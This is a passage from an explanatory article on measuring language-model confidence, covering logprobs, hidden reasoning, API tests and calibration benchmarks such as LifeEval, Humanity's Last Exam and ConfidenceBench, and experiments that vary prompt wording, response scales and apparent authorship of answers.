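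A logprob comes closest to measuring confidence in an answer when the answer is a single token from a fixed list. In a demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o mini to sort headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. For a headline about a tennis champion performing with a symphony orchestra, the model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. One use OpenAI suggests is to accept labels whose probability is above some threshold and send the rest to a person.

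A label with a high probability can still be wrong. In another demonstration, GPT-4o had to decide whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question. OpenAI chose two questions that the article only partly covered. The model answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI says these scores measure certainty in the classification and warns that developers should test them before relying on them.

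**Different tokens can express the same answer.** For a headline about a new smartphone, the two most likely tokens both appeared as "Technology", one with a probability close to 100% and the other close to zero. They are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, perhaps because one includes a space. The duplicate makes no practical difference here, but in the earlier example "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" split the probability in half.

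OpenAI also asked GPT-4o mini to complete a sentence beginning "My least favorite TV". The most likely next token was "show", at 56.18%, and the second most likely was "My", at 43.75%, which would repeat the user's sentence from the start. Both could easily lead to "My least favorite TV show". The probability was split mostly over whether to repeat the user's words, yet OpenAI's program classed "show" as a low-confidence suggestion because it fell below a 60% cutoff. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, but the API gives probabilities only for the text it generated and the alternatives listed at each step.

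**The list of alternatives is incomplete.** When the sentence was "My least favorite TV show is", the three listed tokens had probabilities of 61.94%, 17.75% and 5.08%. Together they account for about 84.8%, so the other 15.2% belongs to tokens the user cannot see. This matters for measures that need the whole distribution, such as entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out:

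$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The three listed tokens contribute 0.755 to the entropy. No unlisted token can have a probability above 5.08%, so at least three tokens must share the remaining probability. If exactly three share it, the total entropy is about 1.21. If it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the total is about 2.90. The same API output is consistent with either figure. A list of 20 alternatives would narrow the range, and for a multiple-choice question with four options, it will often include all four.

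The returned probabilities may also differ from the ones used to choose the token. OpenAI's demonstrations set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely token essentially every time. "Art" would then have had a probability of 100%, but the API returned 97.23%, so the figure must describe the distribution before the temperature was applied. That makes it more useful as a measure of confidence, but it understates how often a user who repeated the request would see "Art".

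### When the working is hidden

OpenAI returns logprobs only for tokens in the visible message, although hidden reasoning tokens count toward the limit on a reply's length. Even if an API returned logprobs for a reasoning model, the answer's tokens would usually have probabilities near 1, because the model would already have reached the answer in its reasoning.

Suppose a model gets the same question 100 times. Its hidden reasoning leads to answer A in 60 runs and answer B in the other 40. In every run, the API shows a probability of about 0.99 for the chosen answer's token. The model would look nearly certain in each run, although it gives A only about 60% of the time.

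The two figures differ because they answer different questions. The API shows the probability of A after one particular chain of working, $c$. The overall probability of A is an average over all the chains the model might have written, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(A) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(A \mid c)$$

If the other answer gets the remaining 0.01 in each run, this comes to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. If A is correct, the right and wrong answers both score 0.99, so the score does not indicate which is right.

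Logprobs for the hidden working would not solve the problem either. They would show how likely one chain was, but there are far too many possible chains to add up. The practical way to estimate $P(A)$ is to count the answers in repeated runs. With only ten runs, there is about a 17% chance that most answers will be B and a 20% chance of a tie. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.05.

Turning reasoning off removes the hidden chain, but the logprobs from GPT-5.4 at `none` then apply to answers the model gives without hidden working. They may be a poor guide to its answers at `high`, which could be more accurate or simply different. OpenAI also advises developers who use `none` to encourage the model to "think" or outline its steps in the reply. If the model does so, the user can read the working and see the logprobs of its tokens, but the probability of the final answer still depends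 on that one chain.

### What outside tests can establish

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested which logprobs the API returns with reasoning set to `none`. One developer found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of the chosen token. When the developer asked for two or more alternatives, GPT-5.1 returned them, but the other three produced a server error. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

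A single test request could easily mislead a developer. If the developer set the number of alternatives but left out a second parameter, the request succeeded but returned no logprobs, as if the model didn't support them. A general server error that later disappears is more likely to be a fault than a change of policy, because when OpenAI refuses on purpose, the API can return a specific message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

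Whether a request is accepted can also depend on the service used to reach the model. In September 2026, APIYI's *GPT-6 Astra Text Generation* reported tests of GPT-6 Astra through three services. APIYI has a commercial interest because it sells access to the model, but its results for OpenAI's own API agree with the official rule. A request with effort `none` failed there. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, accepted the same request, but this doesn't show that the model stopped reasoning or that it would have returned logprobs.

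The third, cheaper service changed `none` to `medium`, and the input grew from 14 tokens to 4,394. APIYI attributes the increase to hidden instructions added to the request. A researcher using such a service would not know all the text that preceded the answer, and Kim and Kang showed how much that text can change token confidence.

None of these tests shows how a company calculates the logprobs it returns. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that OpenAI uses a separate, "fake" softmax that hides special tokens and disguises the probabilities of chosen tokens outside the top 20. The developer gives no evidence for this in the thread, and users cannot check it directly.

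The difference between two tokens' logprobs at the same position should equal the difference between their logits. In OpenAI's headline and autocomplete demonstrations, all 17 differences between the top token and a listed alternative are multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny rounding errors. For "My least favorite TV show is", the differences are 1.25 and 2.5. Logits calculated at high precision would not show such a regular pattern. The model may have used a coarse number format, or OpenAI may have rounded the values before returning them.

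The rounding limits how finely the scores can distinguish close alternatives. If two tokens share all the probability, the leading one can have 50% or 53.1%, but nothing in between. In one of the demonstrations, "is" and "My" are tied at 49.25%.

A user could also compare the returned probabilities with how often the model produces each token. At a temperature of 1, with no hidden reasoning and no other limits on sampling, a first token with a returned probability of 60% should appear about 600 times in 1,000 runs, give or take 15. A count of 700 would show that the returned figure did not describe the sampling process. A count of 605 would support the figure, but could not rule out small distortions or changes to the probabilities of rare tokens. The result would also apply only to that model on that day, because the company can change its software without telling users.

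## Tests of stated confidence against accuracy

To test stated confidence, researchers usually ask a model questions whose answers they know, record its answers and stated confidence, and compare that confidence with how often the answers are correct. The results depend heavily on the choice of questions, so a model can look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another.

### Average overconfidence and its exceptions

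Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their planned analyses in advance. They gave six sets of questions to five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

That nine-point gap hides errors in both directions. The table averages the eleven models' results on each set.

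| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

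The overall figures of 88% and 79% are not simple averages of these rows, and the gap between them depends on the mix of questions. With more reading passages and fewer logic puzzles, the same models might have been underconfident overall.

The logic puzzles come from the American law school admission test. They separate difficulty from subject matter unusually well because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least 95% of them right and stated an average confidence of 94%. The other seven models got 37% right and stated 78% confidence, which is only 16 points lower than the first group even though their accuracy was 59 points lower.

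In HaluEval, the models rated their confidence in answers that the prompt presented as their own. About half of these answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%. o3's was 54%, close to the share of answers that were true. But o3 could have reached that average by rating every answer at 54%, so the average doesn't show that it could tell true answers from false ones.

### LifeEval

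Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that each answer has a known probability of being right. In an ordinary test, each answer is either right or wrong, so researchers need many answers to estimate a success rate. The LifeEval prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

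U.S. government life tables supply the correct probability. For a predicted age $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a current age $a$ and sex $s$, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Suppose a model predicts 78 for a man who has reached 25, with a margin of five years, and states 35%. If the table implies that 28% of such men die between 73 and 83, the model is overconfident by seven points.

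The best possible predictions would have had an average success probability of 56.8%. Ten of the eleven models came within four percentage points of that, so they differed mainly in their stated confidence. The reasoning models were better calibrated, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, stating an average confidence of 34.2% when the true success probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

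Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the best achievable probability. If a model predicts well but always states the same confidence, each point of added difficulty adds a point of overconfidence, so the slope is 1. If its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The chat models averaged 0.732 and the reasoning models 0.168.

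The life tables are public, and some models may have memorized them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in each response and look for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. Those three models also had the lowest expected calibration errors, between 0.025 and 0.031. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the low errors, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an error of 0.040 and strong evidence in only one of its 751 responses.

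### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean.

Suppose a model's chance of success, $q$, varies from question to question around an average of $\mu$, and the model has only a noisy indication of $q$ for each one. Its best estimate lies somewhere between that indication and the average. In the simplest version of this account, the average confidence $c$ on questions with the same true $q$ is

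$$E[c \mid q] = \mu + b\,(q - \mu), \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

where $b$ is the share of the variation in the indications that reflects real differences in difficulty. Subtracting $q$ gives an average overconfidence of $(1-b)(\mu - q)$. This is positive for questions harder than average and negative for easier ones.

With $\mu = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, the model's average confidence is 50% on questions it has a 30% chance of getting right, and 80% on questions it has a 90% chance of getting right. This imaginary model is still perfectly calibrated. The pattern appears only when a researcher sorts the questions by their true difficulty, which the model doesn't have access to. A hard-easy effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is biased.

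The regression argument does not explain two features of the LifeEval results. It attributes the noise to hidden difficulty, but a LifeEval prompt states the margin, and a guess is clearly less likely to be right within one year than within 20. The argument also implies no overconfidence on average over the full range of questions a model expects, yet the models overstated their chances on LifeEval by seven points. Michael and colleagues suggest that models also lack relevant information and have no sign that it is missing.

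A line through the averages for the narrowest and widest margins has a slope of 0.56 and crosses the line of perfect calibration at about 66%. The same models would look well calibrated on a test with a success rate near 66%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from a test at the hard end of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of expert-level academic questions that leading models of the time had failed. It reports a calibration error for each model alongside its accuracy. The final version has 2,500 questions, according to Scale Labs, which publishes the official leaderboard. The measure is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more:

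$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) noted that most models in 2025 had calibration errors above 70%. By May 2026, the best models had errors between 38% and 51%. The table uses Scale AI's figures from that month, as given in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which equals its share of wrong answers.

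| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 63.8% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 53.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 75.6% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 95.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in this group, but its calibration error was less than three points below that of a model that is always certain. GPT-5.4 Pro had similar accuracy and a much lower calibration error. Calibration error can also fall without any improvement in the confidence scores. For a model that always states 100%, the error would fall from 95% to 55% if its accuracy rose from 5% to 45%.

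Some of the apparent overconfidence came from wrong answer keys. In 2025, FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the benchmark's Wikipedia article. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and answers. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. On the full set, the error fell only from 56% to 49%. Its corrected accuracy on that set was 48.2%, and a model with the same accuracy that was always certain would have had an error of 51.8%, so Gemini 3 Pro was still almost as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy.

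The choice of questions also biases the result. The organizers selected questions that models had got wrong, so the exam will contain many on which the usual signs that a model is right are misleading. Scale AI compared the exam with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found that OpenAI's reasoning models stated lower average confidence on the exam, so their stated confidence did vary with difficulty. On the easy problems, o3 was underconfident, and changing the prompt changed its calibration.

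Scale AI also cites SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, where confidence scores based on repeated sampling were better calibrated. Scale AI considers that method too expensive for difficult reasoning problems.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for their benchmark and kept them private so that they would not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions ask about physical events, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down. The rest cover precise arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and details that almost nobody could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

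Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

The guesser is wrong three times out of four but loses little each time because its stated confidence is always low, so a comparison with it is not enough to show that the five models' scores are useless. A more informative comparison is with a constant score equal to the model's own accuracy, $\alpha$, which would give a Brier score of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the term called uncertainty in the three-part formula above. A model has to score below this figure for its individual confidence scores to be more useful than its average success rate.

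| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
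| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 come out about even, and only Flash-Lite clearly fails. The standard also separates the two models that tied for the top score. Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%, so more of Gemini's good score came from getting answers right.

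The benchmark is too small for fine distinctions. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy of 76% is about three points, and running the same questions three times doesn't reduce the part of that error that comes from the choice of questions. Each category has only 50 questions. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

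In *GRACE* (2025), where quiz questions get easier as more clues appear, top human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models. But GRACE's score rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones, so the humans may have scored better on calibration partly because they knew more answers.

### The best recent models

Older and smaller models may account for most of the poor results, and there is good evidence that the best recent models are already close to calibrated. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was 98.0% and its accuracy was 96.5%. On LifeEval, o3's average confidence was within 0.2 points of its average chance of success.

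Size and generation also matter in the broadest comparison. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Claude 3 Haiku had an ECE of 0.498, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.119 and DeepSeek's reasoning model 0.055.

Newer models have produced some of the best individual results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about a collection of invented financial documents. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in 97 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 97 answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct.

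*TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 research-level results in theoretical computer science. At the second-highest reasoning effort, an automatic checker accepted 15.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs, and the model's RMS calibration error was only 4.3 points. Given the hard-easy effect, one would expect heavy overconfidence on such a difficult task.

But these results don't carry over from one test to another, even for the same model. The table shows stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the strongest models in the study by Michael and colleagues.

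| Question set | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | −15.4 | −2.2 |
| SAT-EN | −22.1 | −6.1 |
| BoolQ | −3.5 | +14.5 |
| LSAT-AR | −15.0 | +1.5 |
| LifeEval | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| HaluEval | +1.7 | +8.0 |

On the four multiple-choice question sets, o3's average confidence stayed between 76% and 83%, although its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. Gemini's confidence stayed between 93% and 99%. A model that usually states about 80% confidence will look calibrated on a test where it gets about 80% right, but only by coincidence.

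GPT-5.6 Sol is also overconfident. In Sánchez's test, when it had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5's confidence scores were less reliable below 90%. The 20 answers it scored between 80% and 89% averaged 86% confidence, and 65% of them were right. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, Fable 5's answers scored at 90% or above averaged 93.5% confidence, and 88.9% of them were right.

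Sánchez's study has only 41 questions, each asked three times, so the 123 answers provide much less evidence than 123 independent tests would. An audit found that the marking program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as dates written in an unexpected way. The true overconfidence is therefore probably smaller than these figures, though Sánchez found a substantial number of confident errors with every marking method.

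The proof results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was 4.3 points at one effort setting, but 10.8 at the setting above and 11.7 at the one below. Claude Opus 4.8 had an even lower error, 2.0 points, but the checker accepted just 2.3% of its proofs, or about nine out of 398. A model could get an error that low by stating 2% confidence in every proof. *TCSAlgBench* notes that the low errors do not show that Opus can identify its rare successes.

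### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Users who want to know which answers to check need scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is a poor guide to whether scores do this. Tao and colleagues found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low across the models they tested, and in some cases close to zero. Phi-4-reasoning, a small open model from Microsoft, had one of the lowest calibration errors for confidence stated as a number, 0.075, but an AUROC of only 0.578. OpenAI's o1-mini had a much larger error, 0.218, but a higher AUROC, 0.776.

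Phi-4-reasoning also had the highest accuracy of the models just named, 91.5%, but this may be due more to the procedure than to the model. The researchers dropped an average of 17% of responses because their program couldn't read them. Reasoning models often ran out of space before giving an answer. If that happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions would have been easier than the full test.

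Tao and colleagues also had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, judge how confident each answer sounded from its wording, without seeing the stated number. Averaged over all the models, these judgments did better than the stated numbers on both measures. For weak models, part of the advantage was incidental, because the judge gave low scores to replies that ignored the instructions, and those replies were often wrong. Among stronger models, the advantage in ranking largely disappeared. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.748 with either method, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better with numbers (0.776) than with wording (0.741).

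In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 models answer up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli analyzed the ratings with a method from signal detection theory that psychologists use to study how well people's confidence separates correct judgments from errors. The main measure is equivalent to AUROC.

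Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.806. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.765 and GPT-5.4 had 0.649. GPT-5.4's score was slightly above GPT-4's average in the 2023 tests by Xiong and colleagues, though the questions differed. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.85, higher than Opus's, still had to withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

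AUROC can rise because a model has become better at recognizing its mistakes or because it has stopped making the mistakes it was most confident about. To separate the two, Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 had 80 of these. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly, and average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. This drop is an improvement in recognizing doubtful answers, though 81% is still very high for answers that are all wrong.

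Google's open Gemma models improved by answering more questions correctly. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 82.6% of the 321 questions on which Gemma 3 27B had been confidently wrong. On its new errors, its stated confidence still averaged 90.8%.

The two large studies differ on the subjects in which confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli found the best separation in applied fields such as law and medicine, with a mean AUROC of 0.750, and the worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Tao and colleagues found better separation in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. They asked models for a short step-by-step analysis first, while Cacioli asked directly for an answer and a confidence number. Writing out a calculation may give a model more evidence that its answer could be wrong, but neither study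 tested this.

The form of the confidence question also matters. Twenty of Cacioli's models had taken another test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Across the models, discrimination on that test did not correlate with discrimination on MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, although its numerical confidence scores on MMLU were among the better ones. The two tests also used different questions, so the response format may not be the only cause.

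### Errors that look like miscalibration

Mistakes in data processing can distort findings about confidence. In the first version of the Atlas, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B seemed to have erratic confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli later discovered that the program had supplied 980 of the 1,500 scores itself, filling in 50 whenever it couldn't find a number. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.800, although those responses were not a random sample.

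A similar problem may affect a result in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026), which reports that Kimi K2 was 95.7% confident and 23.3% accurate over four sets of questions. On one set with four options per question, its accuracy was 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in reading or marking the answers.

Some of their confidence figures are also impossible. They report a mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. With that mean, the largest possible standard deviation is about $\sqrt{86 \times 14} \approx 34.7$, which would require every score to be either 0 or 100.

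### What a match with accuracy can show

If a model does well on a test of this kind, its stated confidence predicts whether its answers are correct for those questions and that prompt. This is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a company that tests a model on a representative sample of its own questions can set a confidence cutoff without knowing how the model produces the scores.

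The same result does not show that the numbers reflect a state of the model. A spreadsheet containing the life tables could get an ECE of zero on LifeEval by predicting an age at death and looking up the exact probability for each margin, even though it has no uncertainty of its own. A language model that had memorized the tables could do the same. On other tests, a record of past results could take the place of the tables, as the experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest.

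Poor calibration also doesn't settle whether a model reports its certainty faithfully, because the model may really be confident in a wrong answer, as in the earlier "Sydney" example. A model could also have a useful internal signal that a particular prompt fails to bring out. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to vary the prompt or the model's internal state without changing the question.

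## Experiments that change how the question is put

Any measure of a model's certainty should change when the model's grounds for an answer change, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the scale used for the reply. This invariance test doesn't require an answer key because it compares a model's scores with each other.

Suppose a stated score $c$ depends on the model's certainty $u$ and on other features of the prompt, $x$:

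$$c = g(u, x)$$

If a researcher changes only $x$ and the average score moves, the score depends on more than certainty. If a model states 90% under one wording and 70% under another, at least one of the numbers is wrong as a report of its certainty, and both may be, because the experiment can't show what the certainty was. These conclusions assume that $u$ stayed fixed, and someone outside a closed model can't be sure that it did. A new wording could change $u$ itself, in which case the irrelevant feature would be affecting the certainty rather than the report of it.

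Scores also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) collected repeated self-ratings from Claude for each question. The standard deviation of the ratings for a question averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro but 0.127 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On questions like those in GPQA, a difference of 0.1 between two replies may be noise, so researchers have to average over many questions.

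### Changing the wording and the scale

Small wording changes make little difference to stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on eleven models, mostly open but including GPT-4o. When the answer's meaning stayed the same, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 across the versions on the two question sets for which the main text gives figures. However, a model that always gave 95% as its confidence would have a standard deviation of zero, the best possible result on this test.

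Changing the response scale has a larger effect. Dai and Wang told each model that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty, then varied the two ends. They converted every reply $r$ on a scale from $l$ to $h$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{r - l}{h - l}$$

A model that writes 80 on the usual scale should write 92 on a scale from 60 to 100, because both convert to 0.8. The table shows how well the converted scores separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's ability to answer the questions. A value of 1 means the scores separated them as well as that ability allows, and 0 means the scores did not separate them at all.

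| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 73 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 3 to 38 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Both models are closed, and the open models in the study followed much the same pattern. Accuracy stayed about the same when Dai and Wang changed the number of steps on the scale, so the change in scores did not come from better or worse answers.

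The models did not spread their replies over the 60-to-100 scale. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the usual scale and about 3 points on this one. Part of the drop in the table may come from the method, because Dai and Wang count a score as high if it is above a fixed cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. A reply of 95 is above the 0.9 cutoff on the usual scale, but on the 60-to-100 scale it converts to 0.875, which is below both cutoffs.

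On the scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet 58% of GPT-5.2's replies and 65% of Gemini's were multiples of five. About 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 18% of Gemini's fell clearly outside the permitted range. The models' tendency to give familiar numbers evidently affects the score, though other factors may too.

Dai and Wang recommend the 0-to-20 scale, which did better than the usual 0-to-100 scale for every model they tested, though the improvement for GPT-5.2 was only 0.03. The 0-to-20 scale has 21 possible values, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that already tends to answer in those multiples loses little precision.

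### Changing who gave the answer

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether a model rates an answer differently when the answer appears to be its own. They used six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each question, they placed each of the four options either in the model's own part of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

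The models assigned higher confidence to the same options when the options appeared as their own answers. The researchers later repeated the experiment with one closed model, GPT-5.2. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher confidence and ECE were for the model's "own" answers.

| Form of the confidence score | Confidence, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, six open models | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
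|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +15.8 | +7.6 | +9.8 | +7.7 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 | +17.9 | +8.7 |
| One of seven phrases | +26.8 | +22.2 | +26.1 | +11.3 |

The averages for the open models combine very different results. With percentages, the gap was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen model. The effect also appeared on grade-school math, common misconceptions and questions without options, where the average gaps ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

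The direction of the effect is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users, and if that tendency had dominated, the user's answers would have scored higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model scores an answer higher when it appears to have given that answer itself, because it would otherwise have given a different one. Kim and Kang also found a small bias in open models toward their own wrong answers, although the prompts did not identify who had written them.

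Authorship is arguably relevant, because if a model gets 70% of such questions right, "you chose B" is good evidence for B. In this experiment the evidence was usually false, since the researchers made the model appear to choose every option in turn. A model that believed each claim could reasonably state 70% for each of the four options, for a total of 280%. The totals for "own" answers averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the form of the score, so they don't prove that the models were inconsistent. When the answers came from the user, the totals still averaged 135% to 243%, and authorship can't explain why these exceed 100%.

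Besides the speaker, the wording of the percentage prompt also differs slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

The researchers propose presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a score, a remedy that follows directly from the result. Anyone with API access can do this. On GPT-5.2, it lowered ECE with all three forms of the score. It also improved the Brier score, but the improvement was statistically significant only with phrases. These results are encouraging, but they come from one closed model and one set of questions.

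This result doesn't show that the remedy makes the scores better at identifying errors. Three of the four options were wrong, so a calibrated model's confidence would have averaged 25% across the four. The open models' average was far above that, so anything that lowered their scores would have reduced ECE. A plot of the open models' scores shows no clear separation between right and wrong answers. As with SteerConf, lowering the scores could also make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

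### Changing the answer

The other part of the test is whether the score changes when it should. A model should give different confidence scores to "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, found that it often barely did in two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model up to 30 different answers to the same trivia question, and up to four for multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they recorded the probability of every possible confidence rating. They then compared the resulting distributions, $p$ and $q$, in pairs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

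$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.693 for distributions that don't overlap. Most pairs were close to 0, and the researchers treated anything up to 0.1 as similar. That limit is generous. If a model gave one answer the top rating in 90% of runs and another in 60%, and gave both the same lower rating in the remaining runs, the divergence would be only 0.063.

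Some pairs of answers should get the same rating. The researchers chose answers that differed in content, regardless of which were correct, and two wrong answers may be equally implausible. A further experiment avoids this problem by replacing the answer with meaningless padding tokens, which leaves the model nothing to rate. The ratings were still mostly high in the two examples the researchers show, one from Llama and one from Mistral 7B.

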